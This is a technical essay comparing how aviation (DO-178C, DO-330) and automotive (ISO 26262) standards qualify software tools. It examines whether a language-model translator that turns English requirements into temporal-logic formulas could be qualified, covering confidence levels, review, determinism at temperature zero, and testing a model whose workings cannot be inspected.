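Most of the paper is about step 4, because nobody knows every defect in a tool. The paper compares two strategies on a small example, packaging a software release with Zip.

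The function-based strategy breaks the tool into functions, such as reading, transforming and writing files, and identifies what could go wrong in each. For Zip, this produces several versions of the same failure, because a file's content could be corrupted during any of these steps. A single comparison of the original files with the unpacked ones would catch them all.

The artifact-based strategy examines a tool's output and ignores its internals. Engineers apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of the output, a technique from hazard analysis. For Zip, the potential errors found this way are corrupted file contents and corrupted file properties, such as dates. Comparing the contents would catch corrupted contents, and comparing property listings would catch corrupted properties.

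In a large industrial project, the function-based strategy took significantly more effort than the artifact-based one, which was better at producing descriptions with the right amount of detail. The artifact-based strategy also works when the user does not know the tool's internal functions. If the tool needs qualification, though, knowing those functions helps the engineers plan the tests.

The Tool Chain Analyzer then computes the levels. For each potential failure, it takes the TD rating of the best available check. A use case gets the worst of these ratings, and a tool gets the worst TCL among its use cases. Suppose the project has a TD1 check for corrupted contents but none for corrupted properties. Zip is then at TCL3, and adding a TD1 check for properties would bring it down to TCL1. Two TD2 checks for the same failure still give a rating of TD2.

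In a 2012 paper also titled *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues applied the approach to a real chain of 37 tools with 136 use cases. Under the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The team then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as manually inspecting a log of compiler calls for wrong settings. This brought ten of the 11 tools down to TCL1 and left one at TCL2. The analysis took two days per tool on average.

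These figures are counts of classifications, so they show how much qualification work a project can avoid but not how many tool errors the new checks caught. The checks may also be less independent than they look. Slotosch and colleagues warn that two compilers can share a component, such as a bought-in parser, and so make the same error. They also describe using one compiler to translate both the product and the program that tests it. If the compiler mistranslates the test program, the tests may pass a faulty product.

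Conrad, Munier and Rauch describe a related problem they call "double accounting". A project can cite the same check to lower the confidence levels of several tools, and if that check is weak, all of those levels are too low. The 2009 draft they examined had no rule for such cases, but the final draft of the first edition required engineers to consider the dependency when one tool verifies another's output.

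### How the logic differs from aviation's

Neither DO-178C nor ISO 26262 requires a project to qualify a code generator if the project fully verifies the generated code. The standards differ when the checks are only partial. DO-178C starts from whether the project verifies the tool's output. If it does not, the chance of catching an error elsewhere normally has no effect on the qualification level. Under ISO 26262, that chance helps determine the tool confidence level, and checks that are good but not completely reliable get a middle grade, TD2.

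The two standards also consider the criticality of the software at different points. In aviation, criticality helps determine the TQL. In ISO 26262, the TCL is the same whether the software is ASIL A or ASIL D, and the ASIL only affects the choice of qualification methods.

Aviation is more lenient with tools that can only miss errors, but ISO 26262 is not. ZVEI puts a static analysis tool at TCL3 if no other test looks for the same kind of error, the same level as an unchecked code generator. Reactive Systems generally puts its own testing tool, Reactis, at TCL3 as well (*Tool Classification*). Conrad, Munier and Rauch object that checking tools are less critical and suggest a general reduction for them. That seems reasonable when the tool is one check among several, but a good TD rating already accounts for this. If the tool is the only check, an error it misses ends up in the car just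 like an error that a code generator inserts.

Aircraft projects usually leave compilers unqualified, but Urribarri, a safety engineer at Woven by Toyota, argues that tests of the compiled program can miss some compiler bugs. Urribarri also reports that many vendors have privately qualified compilers based on LLVM, an open-source compiler framework.

Qualifying a tool earns certification credit under DO-178C, but the 2009 draft of ISO 26262 offered no formal credit. Conrad, Munier and Rauch feared that projects would therefore skew their classifications to avoid qualifying any tools. itemis views the incentive to avoid qualification more favourably and advises companies to improve the checks in their process first, then qualify only the tools that still need it. The incentive helps only if projects add real checks instead of just arguing for a better rating.

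ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, the general standard, which sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools cannot contribute to the executable code, T2 tools support testing or verification and could fail to reveal a defect, and T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code. IEC 61508 classifies each tool without considering the checks around it. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual or, if that evidence is unavailable, measures such as back-to-back testing.

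### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO is preparing a third. It opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, so voting runs until early January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication no earlier than 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for the update. The draft's scope still includes "confidence in the use of software tools", and ISO's public summary mentions no change to Clause 11.

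ISO has a separate document on the safety of AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. According to Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool Management for Compliance*, Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 is a suitable way to qualify the tools that developers use to build AI models, such as programs for labelling training data. These tools help produce an AI component for the car, whereas a specification translator would itself be an AI model that engineers use as a tool. Clause 11 does not distinguish between kinds of tools, so engineers would have to rate the translator on the same TI and TD scales as a compiler.

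## Which qualification level would a language-model translator need?

The same translator can need the strictest level of qualification or none at all, depending on what the project does with its formulas. Consider four uses:

- An engineer reviews every formula against its requirement before anyone relies on it.
- A model checker proves that the software satisfies an unreviewed formula, and the project drops some tests because of the proof.
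- Another program compiles an unreviewed formula into a monitor or controller that runs in the product.
- Another program uses an unreviewed formula to generate extra tests, on top of all the tests the project would have run anyway.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, describe a model checker for which language models translate specifications. They list compliance with safety standards among the open challenges.

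### What a wrong formula does

Many tool errors are harmless, as Pothon (2015) explains for code generators in *Dissimilar tools*. If the generator crashes, no code reaches the aircraft. If it writes malformed code, the compiler rejects it. A wrong comment does not change what the code does. A generator's error affects safety only if the code departs from the model and no later step catches it. Similarly, if a language-model translator omits a bracket, the model checker will reject the formula, and a clumsy formula does no harm if it has the right meaning. The translator's dangerous errors are well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

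A formula that is too weak permits some runs that the requirement forbids, so faulty software can pass the model checker. A formula that is too strong forbids some runs that the requirement permits, so the model checker can reject correct designs. These rejections mostly waste time, although an engineer who trusts the formula may change a correct design to satisfy it.

A formula can also be too weak and too strong at once. If the relief-valve requirement was meant to constrain only the valve, and to make it open at the next step without exception, the strong version, G(high implies X(open U normal)), is too strong because it requires pressure to return to normal. It is also too weak because it lets the valve stay shut if pressure is normal at the next step.

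The effects are reversed when the formula is an assumption, so a translator that tends to produce strong formulas errs on the safe side only with requirements. Proofs often rely on assumptions about the software's surroundings, such as the range of values a sensor can report, and Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, stress that engineers must know and justify every one. Suppose a translator turns a sentence about the plant into the assumption that high pressure always returns to normal. The model checker will then ignore every run in which pressure stays high, and it may prove the strong version even though the real valve is too small.

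### The four uses under both standards

| Use of the formula | Effect of a wrong formula | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reviews it | If the reviewer misses the error, a weak formula can let a fault through and a strong one can reject a good design | No qualification, because the project verifies the output | TI2; TCL1 if the review gives high confidence of catching errors, TCL2 if medium, otherwise TCL3 |
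| A proof of it replaces tests | Too weak: a fault passes that the dropped tests might have caught. Too strong: the model checker rejects good software | Criterion 2 if only the proof uses the formula (TQL-4 for levels A and B, TQL-5 for C and D); criterion 1 if engineers also build from it (TQL-1 for level A to TQL-4 for D) | TI2; TCL3 unless other checks would probably expose the error |
| It becomes a monitor or controller | Too weak: the monitor misses a danger, or the controller does something unsafe. Too strong: the monitor raises false alarms, or no controller can comply | Criterion 1, because the output becomes part of the software (TQL-1 for level A to TQL-4 for D) | TI2; TCL3 unless other checks would probably expose the error |
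| It only generates extra tests | Too weak: the extra tests pass a faulty program. Too strong: they fail a correct one | No qualification, because the project claims no credit | TCL1, because the required tests do not depend on the formula |

Under DO-178C, the translator's classification is firm if its formulas are used for review, for monitors and controllers, or for extra tests. If the formulas support a proof that replaces tests, a certification authority would have to settle the level. Under ISO 26262, the main uncertainty is how likely the project is to notice a wrong formula.

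Under FTP 1055, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's paper on tool qualification, a tool needs no qualification if the project does not use it to establish compliance with an objective. A translator that generates tests therefore needs no qualification as long as those tests are extra. If engineers begin to write fewer tests of their own because the generated ones seem thorough, the project is relying on the translator and has to classify it again.

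The relief valve shows how an error could enter the software when the formula is part of the product. Suppose a program builds a controller from the weak version, G(high implies X(open W normal)). A controller that holds the valve open permanently would satisfy the formula, which never requires the valve to shut. With the strong version, the program will fail to find a controller if the plant can keep pressure high whatever the valve does, because no controller can then guarantee that pressure returns to normal.

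A monitor would raise the same alarms with either version, because it can report only what has already gone wrong, and pressure could still return to normal however long it has been high. An error that is serious in a proof may therefore make no difference in another use, so the translator's tests should reflect the project's planned use.

### What a review has to cover

An engineer's review removes the need for qualification only if it is thorough. Pothon requires the project to verify the output as DO-178C describes, using a combination of reviews, analyses and other tools that satisfies every applicable objective. If the formula serves as a high-level requirement, the first level of software requirements below the system requirements, Table A-3 of DO-178C lists these objectives. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, set out which ones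 apply at each software level. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, explain how formal analysis can help meet them.

| Objective in Table A-3 | Software levels | How a project could meet it for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complies with system requirements | A to D | People compare it with the prose; formal analysis would need both sides in formal notation |
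| 2. Accurate and consistent | A to D | A program can look for contradictions between formulas; people judge accuracy against the prose |
| 3. Compatible with the target computer | A and B | Engineers check, for example, that the computer can respond within one step |
| 4. Verifiable | A to C | The planned notation can express it |
| 5. Conforms to standards | A to C | A syntax checker covers most of this, and a review covers the rest |
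| 6. Traceable to system requirements | A to D | The project records which sentence each formula came from |
| 7. Algorithms accurate | A to C | Engineers analyse any algorithm that the formula describes |

Software can do much of this work, but people still have to compare the formula with the prose for the first two objectives. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C never defines "accurate", so they had to assume that the people involved had agreed on a definition elsewhere. Such a definition would have to specify whether a formula is accurate when it captures only one of a sentence's two readings.

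At levels A and B, the project must meet objectives 1, 2 and 7 with independence, which broadly means someone other than the author does the verification. An engineer who prompts the translator, edits the formula and accepts it is arguably its author, so a second engineer would have to review it.

The reviewer should also check whether the translation adds requirements that the sentence does not contain. DO-178C calls requirements that go beyond the system requirements "derived requirements". According to the *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), a project must justify each derived requirement and pass it to the team that assesses system safety. If the sentence was only about the valve, a translator that chooses U over W has added an unreported requirement about pressure. Brown and colleagues point out that formal methods cannot show whether a derived requirement is correct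 or justified, so these requirements also need review.

### Is a formula part of the software?

Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output is "part of the airborne software". Requirements are not code, and formulas used only by a model checker are not installed on the aircraft. Taken literally, criterion 1 would not apply to a translator whose formulas are used only for proof, since it could at worst hide an error.

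FTP 1055 suggests that criterion 1 can also cover tools that write requirements. It lists the outputs of criterion 1 tools as "requirements, architecture, Source Code, Executable Object Code" and two kinds of data file. However, the paper does not discuss formulas or translators, and it is information rather than guidance.

The broader reading makes sense if engineers build from the formula. Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write a function's low-level requirements as formal conditions on its inputs and outputs, then write the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. If a translator wrote these conditions and got one wrong, the programmer could build the same error into the code, and the proof would still succeed. Criterion 1 clearly fits a translator used this way. At Airbus,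 however, engineers write the conditions themselves and check manually that they specify every output in every case.

If the programmers work from the English and only the model checker uses the formula, criterion 2 fits better. Pothon's example of a criterion 2 tool is a proof tool whose results justify dropping tests. Pothon also discusses a project that checks code from an unqualified generator by automatically comparing it with a reference version from a second generator. The second generator's code never runs in flight, so Pothon classifies that generator and the comparison program together as one verification tool, which falls under criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the project also cuts other work. A translator and a model checker could form a similar pair. Pothon's paper is a personal view because the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed dissimilar tools and could not agree.

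The better argument is for criterion 2, as long as the project can show that nobody designs or codes from the formulas. An authority might object that programmers rarely ignore the formulas. When the model checker returns a counterexample, someone reads the formula and may change the code to satisfy it, so a formula that is too strong could still introduce a fault. But a test tool that reports a false failure can have the same effect, and aviation still puts such tools under criterion 3.

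The amount of qualification work depends heavily on the answer. For level A software, criterion 1 means TQL-1, which has 76 objectives by FTP 1055's count, and criterion 2 means TQL-4. Only TQL-5, with 14 objectives, would let the project treat the translator as a black box. A level A project could use TQL-5 if it kept all its tests and claimed a smaller credit. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, a set of slides, gives the example of a model checker that shows that a flight guidance system's low-level requirements comply with its high-level requirements. If the project claims credit only for that check and cuts no other work, criterion 3 should apply.

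### What DO-333 requires when proof replaces tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a project replace some tests with proofs, but the project must still check that each formula correctly expresses its requirement. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* includes the question "Is requirements formalization correct?", which comes from the supplement's version of Table A-3. Brown and colleagues, who helped to draft the supplement, explain that under the 2010 draft, a review or analysis should show that the formula is "a conservative representation of the informal requirement", meaning that it may be stricter than the requirement but not weaker.

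Even the strong version of the relief-valve formula fails this test if the valve must always open at the next step. The formula G(high implies X(open and (open U normal))) would pass, although it still requires pressure to return to normal. Brown and colleagues warn that it may be hard to show that a formula is conservative if its meaning is too far from that of the prose.

A project that wanted to use unreviewed formulas would therefore have to claim that the translator's qualification replaces this review. The authority would have to judge that claim separately from the choice between criterion 1 and criterion 2. There may be little precedent. Military Embedded Systems describes the lack of consensus on how to apply DO-333 as a major obstacle to its use. NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce examples, but its *DO-333 Case Studies* do not represent a complete certification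 effort.

The supplement also requires the project to show that its formal method is sound, that its assumptions are justified and that it has explained any unexpected results. If the proof is about source code, the project must show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities. Moy and Ledinot describe them:

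- check that the proofs fully cover each requirement and that every assumption holds
- check that the set of requirements is complete
- look for unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs
- look for code that no requirement calls for

The completeness check would catch some weak formulas. It tests whether the requirements specify an output for every input condition. Neither the weak nor the strong version of the valve formula specifies what the valve should do if pressure has been normal all along, so an engineer would have to ask the author. The check would not reveal a wrong choice between U and W, because both specify that the valve stays open while pressure is high. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

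HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, says that some testing is always necessary, even with the most comprehensive use of formal methods. Those tests may expose a wrong formula if engineers write them from the English, but under DO-178C this would not normally lower the translator's level.

### The automotive rating depends on the other checks

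Under ISO 26262, the project has to decide how likely its other checks are to expose a wrong formula. Whether the formula is part of the software doesn't affect the tool's impact level, because TI2 covers both tools that insert errors and tools that miss them.

When an engineer reviews every formula, the TD rating depends on how often reviewers notice errors. In *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a personal view from a researcher at General Motors, Ramesh suggests treating the language model as a tool and applying the guidelines for tool validation. For Ramesh, the options are to make a human fully responsible, which Ramesh calls hiding behind the human, or to verify the model's outputs as it produces them. Under Clause 11, making an engineer responsible improves the TD rating only if the project has grounds for confidence that the engineer will catch the errors.

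When a proof replaces tests, the project can use the method of Wildmoser and colleagues, which rates each possible failure by the best check against it and then takes the worst rating. Tests written from the English might well reveal that a formula omits the valve's opening, but they are much less likely to reveal that the translator wrote W where the author meant U, because no finite test can show that pressure will never return to normal. If the project has no better check for that error, the overall rating is TD3 and the translator is at TCL3, however well the tests catch other errors.

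## Does a tool have to be deterministic to be qualified?

DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, let projects qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that "produce the same output for the same input data" when they run in the same environment. A language model can break this rule by translating the relief-valve sentence with U on one day and W on the next. But the FAA later relaxed the rule for most tools, and a project that controls its own computers can make a language model repeatable. It is much harder to show that a repeatable translator will do well on untested sentences.

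### How the FAA read the rule

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order for its certification staff, calls the literal reading of the rule "often too restrictive". The FAA counts a tool as deterministic if someone can show that every output it might produce from a given input is correct. The order gives the example of a diagram-drawing tool that stores each diagram in data tables. Its output depends partly on the sequence of the table entries, which users cannot control. The FAA's reading might allow this tool to be qualified, which the literal reading rules out.

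The FAA made an exception for tools that affect the final executable image, the program that runs on the aircraft. These tools must meet the literal reading of "deterministic". The exception would cover a specification translator whose formulas another program compiles into a monitor or controller, but probably not one whose formulas only a model checker uses.

The FAA's reading is more lenient than the literal one for a drawing tool, but it would be harder for a language model to meet. Some variations are harmless. G(high implies X(open W normal)) and G(not high or X(open W normal)) mean the same thing, and a program can confirm this. But if the translator sometimes writes U instead of W, at most one of the two formulas can be what the author meant. The FAA expected its reading to give engineers "a bounded problem", but a language model that samples its output could produce an enormous number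 of different formulas.

### What the industry made of it

In *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a study for the FAA, Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007) found much confusion about determinism. Companies complained that they did not know how to demonstrate it, and the study concludes that the requirement does not seem realistically testable. The survey evidence is thin, with 28 responses at a 2002 conference and 14 to a follow-up sent to more than 700 people. The vendors' arguments are still useful because they show what people offered as proof of determinism.

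One vendor's tool sorted the blocks of a model by name so that how an engineer built the model would not affect the generated code. When the researchers asked for evidence, the vendor cited more than 6,000 past models, which had tested this property only implicitly. Another vendor argued that DO-178B's definition of determinism concerned only the output, so nobody had to prove anything about the tool's internals. It proposed to demonstrate determinism by rerunning earlier tests and comparing the results. One respondent added that it did not matter whether a tool took a few minutes or an hour to generate the same code, or crashed during data entry, as long as the code was correct.

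Some companies wanted to replace "deterministic" with "predictable". Kornecki and colleagues point out that the two words mean the same thing if "predictable" only means that someone can predict the output. They see an advantage in the new word because people might be able to measure predictability and set a minimum, once someone defines the measure. For a translator, one candidate is the share of repeated runs that give equivalent formulas, but a translator that always made the same mistake would get a perfect score.

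### What the current standards kept

None of the tool qualification entries in the FAA's list of differences between DO-178B and DO-178C mentions determinism. They describe the new criteria and levels and refer to DO-330 for the rest, which the list does not cover. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) gives two reasons for rewriting the rules on tools, and neither concerns determinism. The old names, "development tool" and "verification tool", could mislead people about what a tool did, and some objectives for airborne software made little sense for tools. A stack overflow, for example, is much less serious in an office than in flight. These omissions are weak evidence that the determinism rule has gone, so anyone who wants to qualify a language model would do well to raise the question with the authority early.

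DO-178B's rule on determinism can still apply to some projects. The FAA and EASA let companies with established DO-178B processes, including those for qualifying tools, keep using them for new software. Among other conditions, the FAA requires that the software processes and development environment not change significantly. A team that introduced a language-model translator would probably fail that condition and have to move to DO-178C and DO-330. However, the FAA also allows DO-178B's tool qualification processes for a new tool that helps to modify older software approved under DO-178B, so the rule could apply to a translator used for that purpose.

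Clause 11 of ISO 26262 does not require a tool to be deterministic, and none of its four qualification methods requires identical outputs. Variation still matters when engineers determine a tool's confidence level, because they have to consider every wrong formula the translator might return, including those they have not seen in their trials.

### Why the output varies even at temperature zero

A language model's temperature setting controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same sentence should always produce the same formula. In practice it often does not, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

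Part of the explanation is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers to compute the probabilities for each token.

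The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. To keep the hardware busy, the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The probabilities can therefore change slightly depending on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and all the later text may then differ.

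Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's (GPU's) parallel processors can finish their work does not cause the variation in output when a model generates text, although many engineers had blamed it. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

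To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

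Both descriptions of the birthplace are correct, so the variation at that point would have satisfied the FAA's looser reading. The long identical opening also suggests that a short formula would vary less often than a long answer. But many models write out their reasoning first, which gives the runs more chances to diverge.

The researchers then rewrote the three operations in which the batch size affected the order of the additions. With these "batch-invariant" versions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. A project that translates a few thousand requirements could easily accept this slowdown. LMSYS has since built on the work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

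### What a project can hold fixed

| What the project fixes | What it achieves | What can still change the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at zero | The software always takes the most probable token | Rounding differences between batches |
| The seed, the starting point for the random draws | The draws repeat at temperatures above zero | Rounding differences between batches |
| Batch-invariant operations | The probabilities no longer depend on other requests | A different GPU or software version |
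| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software and the hardware | The translator stays the same from year to year | Any change to the instructions, the examples or the requirement itself |

A project that does all of this on its own computers can meet even the literal reading of DO-178B's rule. It would have to record the GPU type and software versions as part of the tool's environment, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that changing the GPU or the version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, may give different numbers.

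When the model runs on a supplier's servers, the project controls little of this. It can set the temperature and perhaps the seed, but other customers' requests determine the batch size, and the project cannot recreate those requests. The supplier might argue that its server is still deterministic under DO-178B's definition, since the same full set of requests would produce the same answers and the other customers' requests are part of the "environment". That argument is technically sound, but it does not help the project repeat a result. If the supplier also replaces the model without notice, the project cannot rerun its qualification tests on the version it used or reproduce an error found later.

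### A stored formula does not vary

Even if the translator's output varies between runs, a project can keep the product the same by translating each requirement once, storing the formula under version control and using the stored copy in every later proof. According to the FAA's list, a project following DO-178C should be able to regenerate the executable program from archived source code. Programmers aren't expected to write that code identically a second time, and the translator doesn't need to reproduce its formula either, because regeneration can start from the stored copy.

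Storage therefore removes the worry that two builds of the same software will differ, but neither storage nor determinism makes the formula right. Suppose again that the model gives U a probability of 0.8 and W a probability of 0.2. If the author meant W, random sampling will produce the wrong formula four times out of five, and temperature zero will produce it every time. Kornecki and colleagues quote a Software Engineering Institute definition that describes this drawback of deterministic code: "If it fails, it will always fail." If the author meant U, temperature zero will always be right, but it will hide the fact that the model gave W some weight. Repeated sampling might have alerted an engineer to the ambiguity.

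Repeatability makes testing easier. One run of a repeatable translator shows what it will do with a given sentence as long as nothing changes. If a varying translator writes a wrong formula in one run out of five, five independent runs will all be correct about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and the testers will miss the fault. Repeatability also helps engineers who change the translator's instructions to correct an error, because they can run the same sentence again to see whether the change worked. With a varying translator, a correct formula might be luck.

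These are good reasons to prefer a repeatable translator, but they do little to help qualify it. Once an expert has confirmed the formula for a sentence, the project can keep that formula and no longer needs the translator for that sentence. The project needs a qualified translator for sentences that no expert has checked, and a repeatable translator's first answer for those is as uncertain as a varying translator's.

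### Rewording the requirement

Test results apply to new sentences only if the translator treats similar sentences alike. KCG treats similar inputs alike because it follows written rules, but determinism alone doesn't guarantee this. A deterministic translator always gives the same formula for the same sentence, but it could give a very different formula if one word changes.

Kornecki and colleagues treat a code generator as a mathematical function from models to code. In their strictest definition of determinism, this function is a bijection, so two different inputs never produce the same output. That would be a defect in a specification translator, because English has many ways to express one requirement and the translator should give all of them equivalent formulas.

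The relief-valve requirement could also be written this way: "If pressure is high, the relief valve shall open at the next step and shall not close before pressure is normal." An engineer could easily read this as the same requirement. But "shall not close before" suggests W, because it doesn't imply that pressure must ever become normal, while "until" in the original might lead a model to output U. A translator that always wrote U for the original and W for the new version would be deterministic, but testing it on the original would not have predicted its output for the new version.

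Rounding differences alone changed the text in the Feynman experiment, which gives some reason for concern because rewording a sentence changes the model's calculations far more. The formula may still come out the same, since language models learn from many phrasings of the same ideas, but the project would have to measure how often it does. Newcomb and Ochoa's repeated runs do not show how often, because each model received the same requirement every time.

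A project could test this directly by writing several versions of each test requirement, running them all through the translator and using a program to check whether the formulas are equivalent. No expert would have to work out the correct formula first, so the test could cover many more sentences than an ordinary one. Somebody would still have to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, which is difficult for the sentences that are hard to translate. A translator that made the same mistake with every version would also still pass.

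The project could also reduce the variety of wording by requiring authors to use a small set of approved sentence patterns. Tests of each pattern would then be stronger evidence of how the tool handles new requirements. But if the patterns are strict enough, engineers can write a translation rule for each one and qualify an ordinary program that applies those rules, so the project no longer needs a language model.

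## Can a tool be qualified when nobody can inspect how it works?

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and read every number in it, but nobody can yet find in those numbers the rule that leads it to write U for one sentence and W for another. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains why this makes certification difficult. Conventional approval assumes that people design software in a form others can understand and audit, and that the source code traces back to functional requirements. A model's detailed design is produced by a learning process and does not trace directly to those requirements.

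The textbook chapter *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool as "a computer program or a functional part thereof" that helps to develop, transform, test or analyse software, among other things. A language model that translates specifications clearly fits this definition, even if nobody can inspect how it works, so the difficulty is in the evidence needed to qualify it.

### The objectives one by one

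The first seven rows of the table are the user's objectives from Table T-0 of DO-330. The other rows group the objectives for the tool's development and records.

| What DO-330 asks for | Can a project do it for a language-model translator? |
|---|---|
| Establish the need for qualification and the level | Yes. Both depend on how the project uses the formulas |
| Define the tool operational requirements | Partly. Syntax and permitted signal names are easy to specify, but fidelity is not |
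| Install the tool in the project's environment | Yes, if the model runs on the project's own computers |
| Verify that the operational requirements are sound | Doubtful. They have to be verifiable, and there is no general method for verifying fidelity |
| Verify that the tool meets them | Partly. Someone has to know the right formula for each test sentence |
| Validate them against the credit that the project claims | Doubtful. They would have to settle what happens to sentences with two readings |
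| Validate the tool against the project's needs | Partly. Tests on today's sentences may reveal little about tomorrow's |
| Keep version records and assure quality | Yes, if the supplier cannot change the model |
| Analyse known problems | Partly. A wrong formula does not reveal which other sentences have the same problem |
| Specify every function of the tool | No. Nobody can write down how the model gets from a sentence to a formula |
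| Describe the architecture | Yes, but the description does not explain any translation |
| Write low-level requirements and trace the code to them | Only for the ordinary software that runs the model |
| Measure how much of the code the tests ran | Yes, but the result means little |

The code generator KCG and a language model differ most in their low-level requirements. KCG's code implements written translation rules, whereas a language model's code only multiplies matrices and picks tokens. Reviewers can check the model's code like any other, but it would pass review whether the model translates well or badly. If an engineer asked the model to list its rules for translating "until", the list would probably be sensible, but the model's actual translations might not follow it.

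Structural coverage has a similar problem. In a code generator, a line of code that no test has run may point to an untested translation rule. In a typical language model, every sentence goes through the same code, so a single test sentence could run nearly all of it. Validas, the tool qualification company, lists "neuron coverage" among methods for verifying AI. This measures how many of the network's units the tests have activated. It comes closer to the purpose of structural coverage, but a unit is not the same as a translation rule, and sentences that need different formulas may activate many of the same units.

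These gaps rule out TQL-1 to TQL-3. TQL-4 does not require low-level requirements or structural coverage, but the developer still has to supply complete tool requirements and verify the tool against them. A general-purpose model can also write poems and computer programs, and the developer would have to specify those functions or remove them. An ordinary program around the model can remove most of them by permitting only tokens that continue a well-formed formula and only the project's signal names. The developer can specify and test that program completely. But it would allow both the strong and the weak version of the relief-valve formula, and the only requirement for choosing between them would be "write the formula that the author meant". That requirement states a goal but does not describe a function, so the developer could not meet most of TQL-4 either.

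Known problems are difficult to handle at every level. KCG's users can search their models for constructs affected by its listed defects. A translator's developer could also record that the language model mishandles the requirement about manual override under EMCON and HERO, but nobody could tell which other sentences with exceptions would cause the same mistake.

### The case for testing it as a black box

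TQL-5 requires no evidence about a tool's design, so opacity alone does not prevent a language model from qualifying at that level. Projects already qualify commercial test tools this way without seeing their source code, and a translator is easy to run on test sentences. Projects also cannot inspect how the specialists who write formulas today think, although they review the specialists' work.

The opportunity is limited because at levels A and B the project would have to keep all its tests. ISO 26262 is less strict, since validation alone can be enough even for a TCL3 tool and ASIL D software. Validas argues that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 can already provide the necessary confidence in AI development tools. The company sells tool qualification services, so it has an interest in this view, but Clause 11 makes no exception for AI.

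Suppose a team writes these operational requirements for its translator:

1. The output is a well-formed LTL formula.
2. The formula uses only names from the project's list of signals.
3. The same sentence always produces the same formula.
4. If a sentence has more than one reading, the translator returns a question instead of a formula.
5. The formula means what the sentence's author meant.

A program could test the first three requirements on thousands of sentences without human help, but a translator that returned G(high implies open) for every sentence would pass all those tests. Only the last two requirements matter for fidelity, and testing them requires someone who knows what each sentence means.

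### Who knows the right formula?

Software testers call whatever they use to determine the correct result of a test a "test oracle". The Scade language manual is the test oracle for KCG because it defines what every valid model means. Even without a manual, black-box testing works well when a tool's function is precisely defined.

Validas gives the example of a program that calculates an image classifier's accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are right:

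accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. If a tester enters TP = 40, TN = 50, FP = 6 and FN = 4, the program should return 0.9. The tester can also use the definition to choose inputs. The program should handle all ordinary positive counts the same way, so a few examples can represent them, but zeros need their own tests because the program might divide by zero. Testers call such groups of similar inputs equivalence classes.

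A specification translator has no agreed equivalence classes and no agreed definition of the right output. Because that definition is missing, more test data helps less than it does with other opaque models. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, considers a tool that trains a neural network to recognise traffic lights. Guo thinks it almost impossible to judge the network by examining it, and so rates the tool TD3. In a related example, Guo suggests that a project with 500 training images and 500 test images could improve its rating from TD3 to TD1 by using many more images. That may be optimistic. But people can label a picture of a traffic light at a glance, while to label the relief-valve sentence they have to find out whether its author was also thinking about the size of the valve.

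The author may not read LTL and may never have thought about pressure that stays high forever, but an engineer could describe that run in plain words and ask the author whether it should count as a violation. The answer would decide between U and W. With enough such interviews, a team could build a set of test sentences with formulas it trusts, then establish how the translator handles those sentences.

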